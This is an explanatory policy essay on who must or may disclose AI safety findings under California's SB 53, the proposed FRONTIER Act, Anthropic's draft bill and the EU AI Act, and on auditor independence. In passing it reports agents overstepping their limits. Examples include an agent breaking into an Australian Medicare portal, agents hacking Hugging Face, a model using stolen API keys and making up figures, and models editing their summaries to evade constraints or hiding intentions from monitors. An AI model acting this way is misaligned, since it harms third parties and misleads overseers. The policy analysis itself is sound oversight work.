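# Who must disclose AI safety findings, and who may: duties and rights of external auditors and employees

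## What is a safety finding, and how does a duty to disclose it differ from a right?

Developers, the companies that train and deploy advanced AI models, hold most of the evidence about what those models can do and how they go wrong. Employees usually see that evidence first, and outsiders whom a developer engages to test a model or check its safety practices see some of it. Governments and the public mostly see what the developer, its employees or these outsiders pass on. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains rules on who must disclose such evidence and who may do so without punishment. California adopted its own rules in 2025, and in late 2026 Australia's government was considering mandatory reporting.

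An incident in Australia illustrates how much can depend on the company's own decision. In June 2026 OpenAI set an unreleased agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then found a way to run instructions on the server of a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI later reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. These details come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

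The Australian government's own systems missed the Medicare breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found it only because the company reviewed old training and evaluation runs after its agents hacked the US technology firm Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed an inbox that the agency Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public on 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach. The government was responsible for some of the later delay. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon, and it took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, according to Information Age.

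OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). A witness from Anthropic, a rival developer, told the same hearing that his company would have given notice within days. But *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* (The Indian Express) lists Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI among developers that reported similar incidents months late.

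Australia therefore had nothing to investigate until 10 September. OpenAI chose to search its old runs, judged that this one warranted a report, and chose which inbox to send it to. California's main AI safety law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), similarly depends on developers' disclosures, because officials can't verify an incident they have never heard of. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's approach as one in which developers disclose evidence about risk and government bodies verify it.

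Australia's government has since accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the case. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Accepting it commits the government only to considering such reporting. The published review creates no new duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

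### What counts as a safety finding

A safety finding is evidence that an AI system, or the way its developer handles it, creates a risk of serious harm. The evidence doesn't have to amount to proof. A person can have good grounds for a report and still be wrong, and laws that protect people who make such reports usually require only a reasonable belief.

The definition is wider than "security incident" because a company might keep quiet about misbehaviour that it places outside that category, as OpenAI did in another episode. In September 2026, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective published a report on roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on DSEwiki, a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. They had worked from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).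 OpenAI officials already knew about the posts. The company said it had not disclosed them because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had reported before, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. In a statement carried by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI added that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting this sort of misbehaviour.

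Later that month OpenAI published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* summarises the "misalignment" it covers as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. That is too broad to define a safety finding, since a fabricated citation would qualify. It is also too narrow, because a model that carries out a dangerous task on request may not count as misaligned, and a developer's misleading statement about its model is not model behaviour.

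Safety findings come in three kinds, and the law treats them differently.

The most familiar kind of safety finding is a dangerous capability or behaviour of the model itself. It may be a single event, such as the Medicare access, or a lasting property, such as the ability to break into networks. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a case, released by OpenAI with its framework, in which a model looking for a company's earnings figures searched for exposed API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach online services), used them without permission, and made up the figures when it still could not get them. In another case, OpenAI found 27 instances of a model editing the summaries it used to continue its work so that it could disregard its normal constraints.

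CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that many of the most alarming examples of such findings come from staged experiments, in which researchers give a model a goal and then introduce a threat of shutdown or a chance to escape oversight. A staged result can still be a safety finding because it is evidence of what a model might do under certain conditions, but whoever reports it ought to describe those conditions.

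A false or selective safety claim is a finding about the developer. For example, a developer might deny in a risk report that its model has an ability it does have. Selective claims are harder to spot because every sentence can be true. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, but it set the terms of their review. Fortune (2026) reported that the review covered roughly the week around the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. These limits don't make the reviewers' conclusions wrong, but a reader who took their work for a full account of the summer's incidents would have been misinformed.

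The last kind of safety finding is a breach of the law or of the developer's own safety framework, which is its published plan for assessing and managing severe risks. Examples include missing a reporting deadline and releasing a model before completing the tests the developer promised in its framework.

### Why a serious finding may reveal no breach of law

Laws mostly govern what companies do, so a developer commits no offence by discovering that its model can break into computer networks. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), written for developers' staff, explains that SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. A large developer is one with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Failing to follow the framework breaks the law, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $1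 million. But the developer writes its own framework, so it can promise little, keep those promises and still release a dangerous model. An employee who found the danger would then have no breach of law to report.

Incident reporting leaves gaps too. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Kodama and Chen list what qualifies:

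- death or injury from loss of control of a model
- a catastrophic risk that materialises
- unauthorised access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury
- a model's deceptive subversion of its developer's controls

The Medicare access doesn't fit any of these well. There are no reports of injuries or stolen weights, and the published accounts describe an agent searching for answers, not deceiving the company that ran it. If it had qualified and the reporting period had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by 27 August, two weeks before anyone in Australia got an email.

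Kodama and Chen also note that a model's behaviour in tests designed to elicit deception does not count as an incident of deceptive subversion. This exclusion seems sensible, because otherwise every test that succeeded in eliciting deception would require a report to the state. But it also means that the reporting rule does not cover the staged experiments that supply much of the evidence on deceptive models.

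Australian law may not have helped either. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a press account, reports that the agent accessed the data without breaking any current law. According to the same account, the federal police said they did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime, so whether the access was legal was never properly tested. Still, the case illustrates what a law would miss if it protected only people who report illegal conduct.

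### Who comes to hold findings

The SB 53 reporting duties just described fall on developers as companies. But a company learns things through people, who differ in what they see and what they could lose.

External auditors check a developer's safety claims or practices and report the result, so they are well placed to notice a claim that doesn't match the evidence. Evaluators test the model, and may know its capabilities in detail without knowing what the developer has told regulators. Embedded evaluators do similar work from inside the developer, with access close to that of staff, so they can see things that an outsider with a few weeks of access would miss. The arrangements for disclosing what these groups find are still unsettled. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would review its approach to third-party testing and establish clearer processes for incident notification and escalation,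 which suggests that its existing processes were not very clear.

Among employees, safety staff see the raw results. The executive who signs a risk report has vouched for its claims but may have read only a summary of those results. Other staff come across findings by chance while doing other work. Contractors often see only part of the evidence. Former employees remember what they saw but can no longer check it. The developer cannot dismiss them, though it may still have some control over their equity.

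### Four legal positions and three recipients

Anyone who holds a finding is in one of four legal positions.

| Position | If the holder discloses | If the holder stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden to disclose | Breaks a contract or a law | No penalty |
| Free but unprotected | Breaks no rule, but the developer may lawfully retaliate | No penalty |
| Protected if they disclose | Retaliation is unlawful | No penalty |
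| Obliged to disclose | Complies with the law; needs separate protection from retaliation | Faces a penalty |

A protected right to disclose shields people from retaliation for reporting a safety finding. A duty to disclose penalizes them for withholding one, but does not automatically protect them when they report it. If legislators impose the duty without the protection, anyone with a finding must choose between risking a fine by staying silent and risking their job by disclosing it.

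A duty and a right also differ in what outsiders can infer from silence. If an evaluator merely has a right to report and says nothing, there may be nothing to report, or the evaluator may want another contract. Under an enforced duty, silence is at least some evidence that there was nothing to report. A duty also makes it harder for a developer to pressure the holder, who can answer that the law requires disclosure. But a duty leaves less room for judgement, since the holder may have to report a result that looks premature or trivial, where someone with a right could wait for a second test.

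A duty or right to disclose a finding needs a recipient. An internal report goes to a manager, a board or another body within the developer. An external report goes to a regulator, a law enforcement body or a legislature. Public disclosure goes to the press, researchers or everyone. The Medicare finding reached OpenAI's security team by 12 August, the government on 10 September, and the public about two weeks later, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it.

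Whether a person has a duty or a right to disclose a finding can depend on who receives it. Under SB 53, a California employee who works on risk assessment is protected when reporting evidence of a catastrophic danger to the state Attorney General, federal authorities, a supervisor or a colleague with power to fix the problem. Kodama and Chen's list of recipients does not include journalists. If the employee's contract also requires internal reports of test results and forbids publication, the employee must report the results to a manager, has a protected right to report them to the Attorney General if they show such a danger, and may not give them to a newspaper. An outside auditor could have a duty to report to a regulator, as some AI bills provide, but only a right to publish.

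Company policy can also govern disclosure. Under OpenAI's framework, any employee may flag a case and ask for public disclosure, but technical staff decide, according to ITPro. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those that may require notice to a third party, have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News. An incident like the Medicare one would probably count as complex, although Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately. The framework gives employees a way to request disclosure but no legal right to bypass the staff who decide.

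### An invented example

Suppose a developer called Larkfield plans to release a model in nine days. Its risk report states that the model cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help. An outside evaluator, testing under contract, sees the model break into a simulation of such a network without help in four out of ten attempts. A researcher on Larkfield's staff saw the same result a month earlier. The head of safety signed the risk report, and it is unclear whether he knew about her result. A contractor who grades transcripts read one log in which the model took over a server, but did not know what Larkfield had claimed.

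The evaluator has a capability finding and evidence that the risk report contains a false claim. The claim may be an honest mistake if Larkfield gave the model weaker tools in its own tests. A breach is harder to establish. If Larkfield promised in its framework to hold back any model with this ability, the release would break that promise, but the release is nine days away. The best time to disclose is before the release, and so before the clearest breach has happened. If Larkfield is a large developer under SB 53 and has already published the report, the false statement may itself be a violation.

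Their legal positions also differ. The evaluator can tell Larkfield, but the testing contract may forbid publishing the result, and whether the evaluator must report it to a regulator depends on what the law requires of outside evaluators. The researcher may be protected if she goes to the Attorney General. The head of safety could correct the report, but he would have to admit that he signed something untrue. The contractor is not an employee, so a law that protects employees may not cover him, and a single transcript may not be enough to support a reasonable belief that anything is wrong.

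## What must outside auditors report under AI laws and bills?

Larkfield's evaluator, who saw a model do something the developer had said it couldn't do, probably has no legal duty to tell a regulator. Congress had passed no federal AI law by October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The frontier safety laws of California and New York put their reporting duties on developers. Illinois has gone further, and IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes required independent audits as the main difference between the Illinois legislation and those laws.

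A law can require an audit without requiring the auditor to report to anyone except the developer that hired it. Who must send the report therefore matters as much as what triggers it, who receives it and how quickly.

### The FRONTIER Act and its prospects

The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) contains the most detailed reporting duties for outsiders. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It had five original cosponsors, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

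The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting. It would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors with people doing little of the work. The bill will lapse if it isn't enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the July text is unlikely to become law as written. It is still the most complete attempt so far to specify what an outside examiner of an AI developer must report.

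The bill applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it sorts them by their finances over the previous three years. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, must hire an auditor every year. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development, must do the same and also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a body licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

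### The annual auditor reports to the developer

Under section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act, the annual auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report and gives it to the developer, and the auditor has no further duty to report.

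The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who have opted in. A separate clause requires the developer to give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, so at least one official should eventually see the whole report, though possibly a month after the developer does.

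Developers write their own frameworks, so an auditor who discovered that Larkfield's model could break into networks might still truthfully report that Larkfield had fully complied with its framework. The bill would reduce this problem by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks, though how much it helped would depend on those requirements.

Section 4(c) contains no instructions for an auditor who discovers an urgent danger. Elsewhere, the bill provides for a confidential channel through which any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary, and an auditor could presumably use it. However, the developer may impose confidentiality requirements on its auditor, and the bill doesn't exempt such reports from them. The channel also covers only incidents, and a dangerous ability found in a test might not count as one.

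Evaluators whom a developer hires only to test a model have no reporting duty under the bill. The developer must publish the results of its risk assessments for each new model and disclose how far it used third parties. An evaluator who works as an IVO's subcontractor does have a duty to report, because subcontractors take on all of the IVO's duties for their part of the work.

### The IVO reports to the government and the developer

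An IVO has a broader task than the annual auditor. It continuously assesses whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation are good enough, and it also covers models that the developer uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from control.

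The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. It sends each final report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The report must identify any failure or weakness, recommend corrections, and describe any limits on what the IVO could examine. An IVO would therefore have to disclose restrictions like those OpenAI placed on the outside review of the Hugging Face breach. The IVO's lead partner must certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material.

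The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing how it will carry out the recommendations, and the IVO has seven days to give its opinion of that plan. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion and must publish a redacted copy of the report. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a critical safety incident.

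None of this guarantees that the developer will fix the problem. The developer faces penalties of up to $1 million a day if it fails to respond or misrepresents its response, but the bill sets no penalty for not carrying out a recommendation. The bill directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might fill that gap. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model and welcomed the bill, asked for stronger government tools to make companies close gaps early "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

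### Supplemental reports between assessments

Six months is a long time in AI development, so the FRONTIER Act also requires supplemental reports. An IVO must send one within seven days of determining that:

- its earlier finding of adequate mitigation no longer holds
- the corrections it recommended would no longer be enough
- something the developer told the government in response to an earlier report is no longer accurate, or is materially misleading

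The table shows the latest date for each step if everyone uses all the time available and each document arrives on the day its author sends it. It also includes the separate 72-hour referral, assuming the IVO recognises an imminent catastrophic risk on day 0.

| Latest day | Who acts | What they send | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | IVO | Nothing yet; it determines that an earlier conclusion no longer holds | None |
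| 3 | IVO | Referral, if it has also found an imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce |
| 7 | IVO | Supplemental report | Under Secretary and developer |
| 14 | Developer | Description of its corrective actions | IVO |
| 21 | IVO | Opinion on whether those actions are adequate | Developer |
| 28 | Developer | Its response, with the IVO's opinion | Under Secretary |

The government has the finding by day 7. The remaining three weeks cover the developer's response, and the IVO's opinion of that response again reaches the government through the developer. If the IVO concludes on day 21 that the proposed fix is inadequate, it tells the developer, which has another week to pass that opinion on to the government.

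Suppose Larkfield is a very large developer, the evaluator is its IVO, and the IVO reaches its conclusion nine days before the release. The supplemental report is due two days before the release, and Larkfield's reply is due five days after the release. Larkfield may release the model before replying, because a supplemental report doesn't pause the release.

The public might not learn of the change until the next six-monthly report. The bill's publication rule covers the regular assessment reports but not the supplemental ones, and documents that the Under Secretary receives under this part of the bill are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

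The triggers also leave a gap at the start of an engagement. All three refer back to an earlier report, so an IVO that found the danger before finishing its first assessment would have no report to supplement. Unless the danger was imminent, the IVO could wait to report it in that assessment.

### When an IVO must go to the Secretary of Commerce

The strictest duty applies when an IVO determines that a model falls short of the mitigation standard "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk." The IVO must then refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists this referral among the main features of the IVO system. The bill does not require the IVO to tell the developer about the referral.

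A referral is valuable in large part because the Secretary can act on it, though the Secretary may decide not to. If the Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a provisional order can suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if there isn't time. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order can follow.

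How often IVOs would make referrals depends on how they read the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a chance of disaster, so read literally, the definition covers a chance that exists now even if the disaster isn't close. A released model that could help someone carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack would then pose an imminent risk even if nobody was planning one. An IVO might instead read "imminent" in its everyday sense and wait for signs that an attack was about to happen. Larkfield's IVO would probably have to make a referral within 72 hours under the literal reading, but would probably have to file only a supplemental report under the everyday one.

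The mitigation standard also narrows the duty. Because it weighs a model's benefits against its risks, an IVO could find a serious present danger, judge the benefits greater, and have no duty to refer it. That is a difficult judgement to leave to a testing organisation, because it requires estimating the model's value to society, which tests such as simulated network attacks don't measure.

Developers' and IVOs' deadlines also start at different points. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient to support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, even if it hasn't yet reached that conclusion itself. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the discussion draft behind the bill allowed 15 days. An IVO's deadline starts only when it makes a determination, and the bill doesn't limit how long it may consider the evidence first. The IVO therefore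 has time to run a second test, which could prevent a false alarm, but a reluctant IVO could also delay a referral by continuing to test.

Under the bill, an IVO "may refer" any violation of section 5, which contains the IVO rules, to the Attorney General and to state attorneys general who have opted in. If Larkfield refused to hand over its test records, for example, the IVO could refer the refusal or try to settle the matter itself. The IVO therefore has a right to report a breach of those rules, but a duty to report an imminent catastrophe. This seems right, because a breach may be as minor as a reply that is a day late, and a dangerous model may not break any law.

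But the clause that lets IVOs refer breaches doesn't cover the ban on knowingly false statements in a developer's public report on a new model, because that ban is in section 4. An IVO that found such a statement could still mention it in an assessment report if it was relevant to the developer's governance.

### What silence would cost an IVO

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that fails to make a required referral loses its licence, because the Under Secretary must revoke the licence of any IVO that has failed to comply with its obligations under section 5. This is the main penalty an IVO risks by not reporting, since the bill sets no fine for failing to make a referral and shields IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophes. The bill also forbids IVOs to knowingly omit material facts from a report.

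Revocation could seriously threaten an organisation whose main business is verification. But its deterrent effect depends on someone discovering that the IVO failed to report, and it would be hard to prove that an IVO made a determination it never wrote down.

A different ground for revocation may have more influence on what IVOs report. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified fails to meet the mitigation standard. The IVO keeps its licence only if it shows that it identified the failure in a report, that it recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer was at fault for not carrying out the fix. An IVO with doubts about a model therefore has a strong reason to put them in writing, even if no one could prove that it reached a formal determination.

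This could also lead an IVO to report defensively, listing every weakness it can think of so that it can later point to a warning about whichever one caused harm. Having to recommend an adequate correction for each weakness limits this somewhat, since a vague warning wouldn't protect its licence. The annual compliance auditor has no licence under the bill, so it faces no comparable pressure.

### Anthropic's rival draft

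In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft federal bill. According to CNA, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department under the draft and periodically evaluate a developer and its models. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The developer could pay the evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

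Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) calls the document an early, private draft, so its wording may change. As reported, it differs from the FRONTIER Act in several ways:

| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Licensed IVO | Evaluator registered with the Commerce Department |
| What triggers the report | Inadequate mitigation that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | An imminent enumerated risk |
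| Deadline | 72 hours after the determination | 72 hours after completing the assessment |
| Recipient | Secretary of Commerce | Commerce Department |
| Who can halt the model | The Secretary | A federal judge, at the department's request |

The two 72-hour deadlines could produce very different dates. Suppose an assessment takes six weeks and the evaluator becomes convinced of an imminent danger after one week. Under the FRONTIER Act, the referral is due by day 10. Under Anthropic's draft, if the press account reflects its wording, the report isn't due until day 45. The evaluator would have the right to report during those five weeks, but no duty to.

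Anthropic's draft also covers fewer kinds of danger than the FRONTIER Act. It would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act's harm thresholds are almost the same, but that bill also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some crimes that a model commits on its own.

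Anthropic's approach may reach more developers, however. The draft grew out of a policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. The framework would cover any company that trains large models and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. A company that has earned $1 billion and spent $2 billion in each of the past three years would need an independent evaluator under Anthropic's framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would fall short of both thresholds for an IVO and would have only an annual compliance auditor, who would have no duty to alert the government.

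The June framework proposed that the evaluator publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, including any disagreement with the report's main claims. It set no deadline for the review and contained no 72-hour duty for evaluators. Evaluators would be barred from disclosing confidential information but otherwise generally free to publish what they liked, including concerns about how the developer had treated them. Under those terms, Larkfield's evaluator could tell the public that it disagreed with the claim about network attacks. Neither CNA nor Baker Botts mentions whether the draft bill keeps this freedom to publish.

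An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft reflects the framework's proposals and would let the government block or deter dangerous deployments. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done. He also considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. On the evaluator's duty to report, the framework sets a later deadline and lists fewer dangers than the Act, which supports his view, but it also covers more developers, which counts against his view.

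Another objection concerns state law. Baker Botts reports that the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In its framework, Anthropic accepted this kind of override only in exchange for a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures it proposed. If the draft omits the published reviews, it seems unlikely to meet that condition. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would restrict state law in the same three areas, but Trahan's reworked version would override only state laws that are less strict, according to Lau and colleagues.

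### Illinois, California and the White House Accord

The dispute over state law matters most for Illinois, where SB 315 requires large developers to obtain independent audits from 2028. In June 2026, Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* listed the bill as awaiting signature. By September, Saxena counted Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws, and Trahan's office said the FRONTIER Act would move the subject of those laws to the federal level. Congress has about a year to replace the Illinois audit requirement before the first audits are due.

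The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers, including third-party audits. A state rule that applied only to auditors, such as a duty to warn the state attorney general of a danger, might still be allowed under this wording. But it would be of little use if the state could no longer require the audits that might reveal the danger.

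California legislators have addressed auditor reporting in two bills. The early 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. Those bodies would have reported annually to the Attorney General and the legislature, mostly providing aggregated information about models' capabilities and risks. Such a report might describe a trend in network attacks, but it would not be a quick way to warn anyone about Larkfield's model.

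AB 1405, as the State Assembly passed it in 2025, provided for a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report an auditor's misconduct. A register helps the state identify auditors and act against bad ones, but it does not by itself require an auditor to tell the state about a dangerous model. Legislators can change a bill substantially before it becomes law, so any duties that auditors in California now have depend on the final texts of both measures.

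The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on developers' voluntary promises, which are not legally enforceable. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor hired under the Accord might promise in a contract to report certain findings, but the Accord creates no legal penalty for an auditor who says nothing.

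### The European Union's outside experts

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. This duty applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Its deadlines for a first report run from two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that such deadlines vary widely between jurisdictions, with New York's RAISE Act setting 72 hours and others using tiers.

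Signatories to the Code also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model that poses systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if they have searched properly and failed to find a qualified evaluator. They then include any available reports from the evaluators in the safety report they send to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality obligations allow.

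So an evaluator's finding can reach the regulator through the developer. The evaluator doesn't sign the Code and has no duty under it to contact the AI Office.

The AI Act gives a separate power to a scientific panel of independent experts, whom the Commission selects. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The alert must give the panel's reasons, the relevant facts and a point of contact at the developer. The Commission may then demand information or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to.

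The panel has no deadline and faces no penalty for staying silent, so it has a right to report rather than a duty. In some respects that right is easier to use than the powers of an American IVO would be. The panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk, whereas an IVO's referral requires a determination that the risk exists and is imminent. The panel's members are also appointed by the Commission rather than by the developer under examination.

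The panel lacks an IVO's view from inside the company. It can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but it needs some idea of what to ask for. If Larkfield operated in Europe, the panel could raise an alert over the evaluator's result, but it would first have to hear about the test, and the evaluator's contract might forbid mentioning it.

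## How independent are the outsiders who examine AI developers?

Developers don't appoint the EU's expert panel, but the panel sees little of what happens inside them. Outsiders who see more have usually been invited by a developer, on terms it helped to write. A legal duty to report wouldn't achieve much if Larkfield could pick an evaluator that rarely finds fault, or hide worrying test results from it.

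An outsider is independent to the extent that it can reach an unwelcome conclusion and make it known without the developer being able to prevent or punish this. That is hard to judge as a whole, so it helps to ask narrower questions:

- Who chooses the outsider, and the individuals who do the work?
- Who pays?
- Who can end the work, or decline to renew it?
- Who decides what the outsider sees?
- Who controls what it publishes?
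- Do people move between the outsider and the developer?

An evaluator can be independent in one respect and not in another. Larkfield's evaluator might be funded by charitable donations but have a contract that forbids it to publish, or it might be free to publish but get half its income from Larkfield. A law that overrode confidentiality clauses would help a lot in the first case and much less in the second.

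### METR's early tests and its 2025 review

METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, and later warned people not to regard that work as an audit. It worked under nondisclosure agreements, so it had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect a release. With GPT-4, METR couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI released. METR wanted to correct a belief that it officially oversaw all the main developers and "would tell us if anything really concerning was happening". Anyone who believed this would have taken METR's silence as good news, when METR might have been silent because of a contract.

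The terms were better by 2025, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains in unusual detail. That August, Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft of a report on its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In it, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of the models taking harmful actions on their own that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic also shared a critique by its internal reviewers and some of its raw test data.

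METR then asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on. One concerned training pressure on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out of the text that monitors read. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

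METR had few ways to check whether Anthropic's answers were honest. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it finished the review. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer model. It acknowledged that it took many of Anthropic's claims on good faith, and that its methods wouldn't work against a developer trying to game the review.

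Anthropic read the review before publication because of a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and made no changes. METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would look only for leaks of confidential information and would not be approving conclusions about risk. This worked, though an informal understanding would offer little protection if the two organisations fell out. Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on how much the redactions in the risk report covered, whether the stated reasons for them were good, whether they balanced commercial interests against transparency, and whether they hid anything material to METR's disagreements. METR judged the redactions reasonable. Such comments are useful because readers can't otherwise tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

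METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, so this review can't show what would have happened if it had disagreed. A 2026 review is better evidence, because METR published an adverse finding and kept its relationship with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) examined the section of a later Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey about staff's use of the model that METR thought revealed little about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. METR based its finding partly on confidential material, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it has given any other evaluator.

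### METR inside Anthropic

The outside review of the Hugging Face breach in August 2026 had worse access, since OpenAI set the review's terms and it covered only about a week. METR had published its own ideas for such inquiries a month earlier. They include examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. By October METR was also investigating incidents at Anthropic in which Claude models had left supposedly sealed test environments and got into other organisations' systems.

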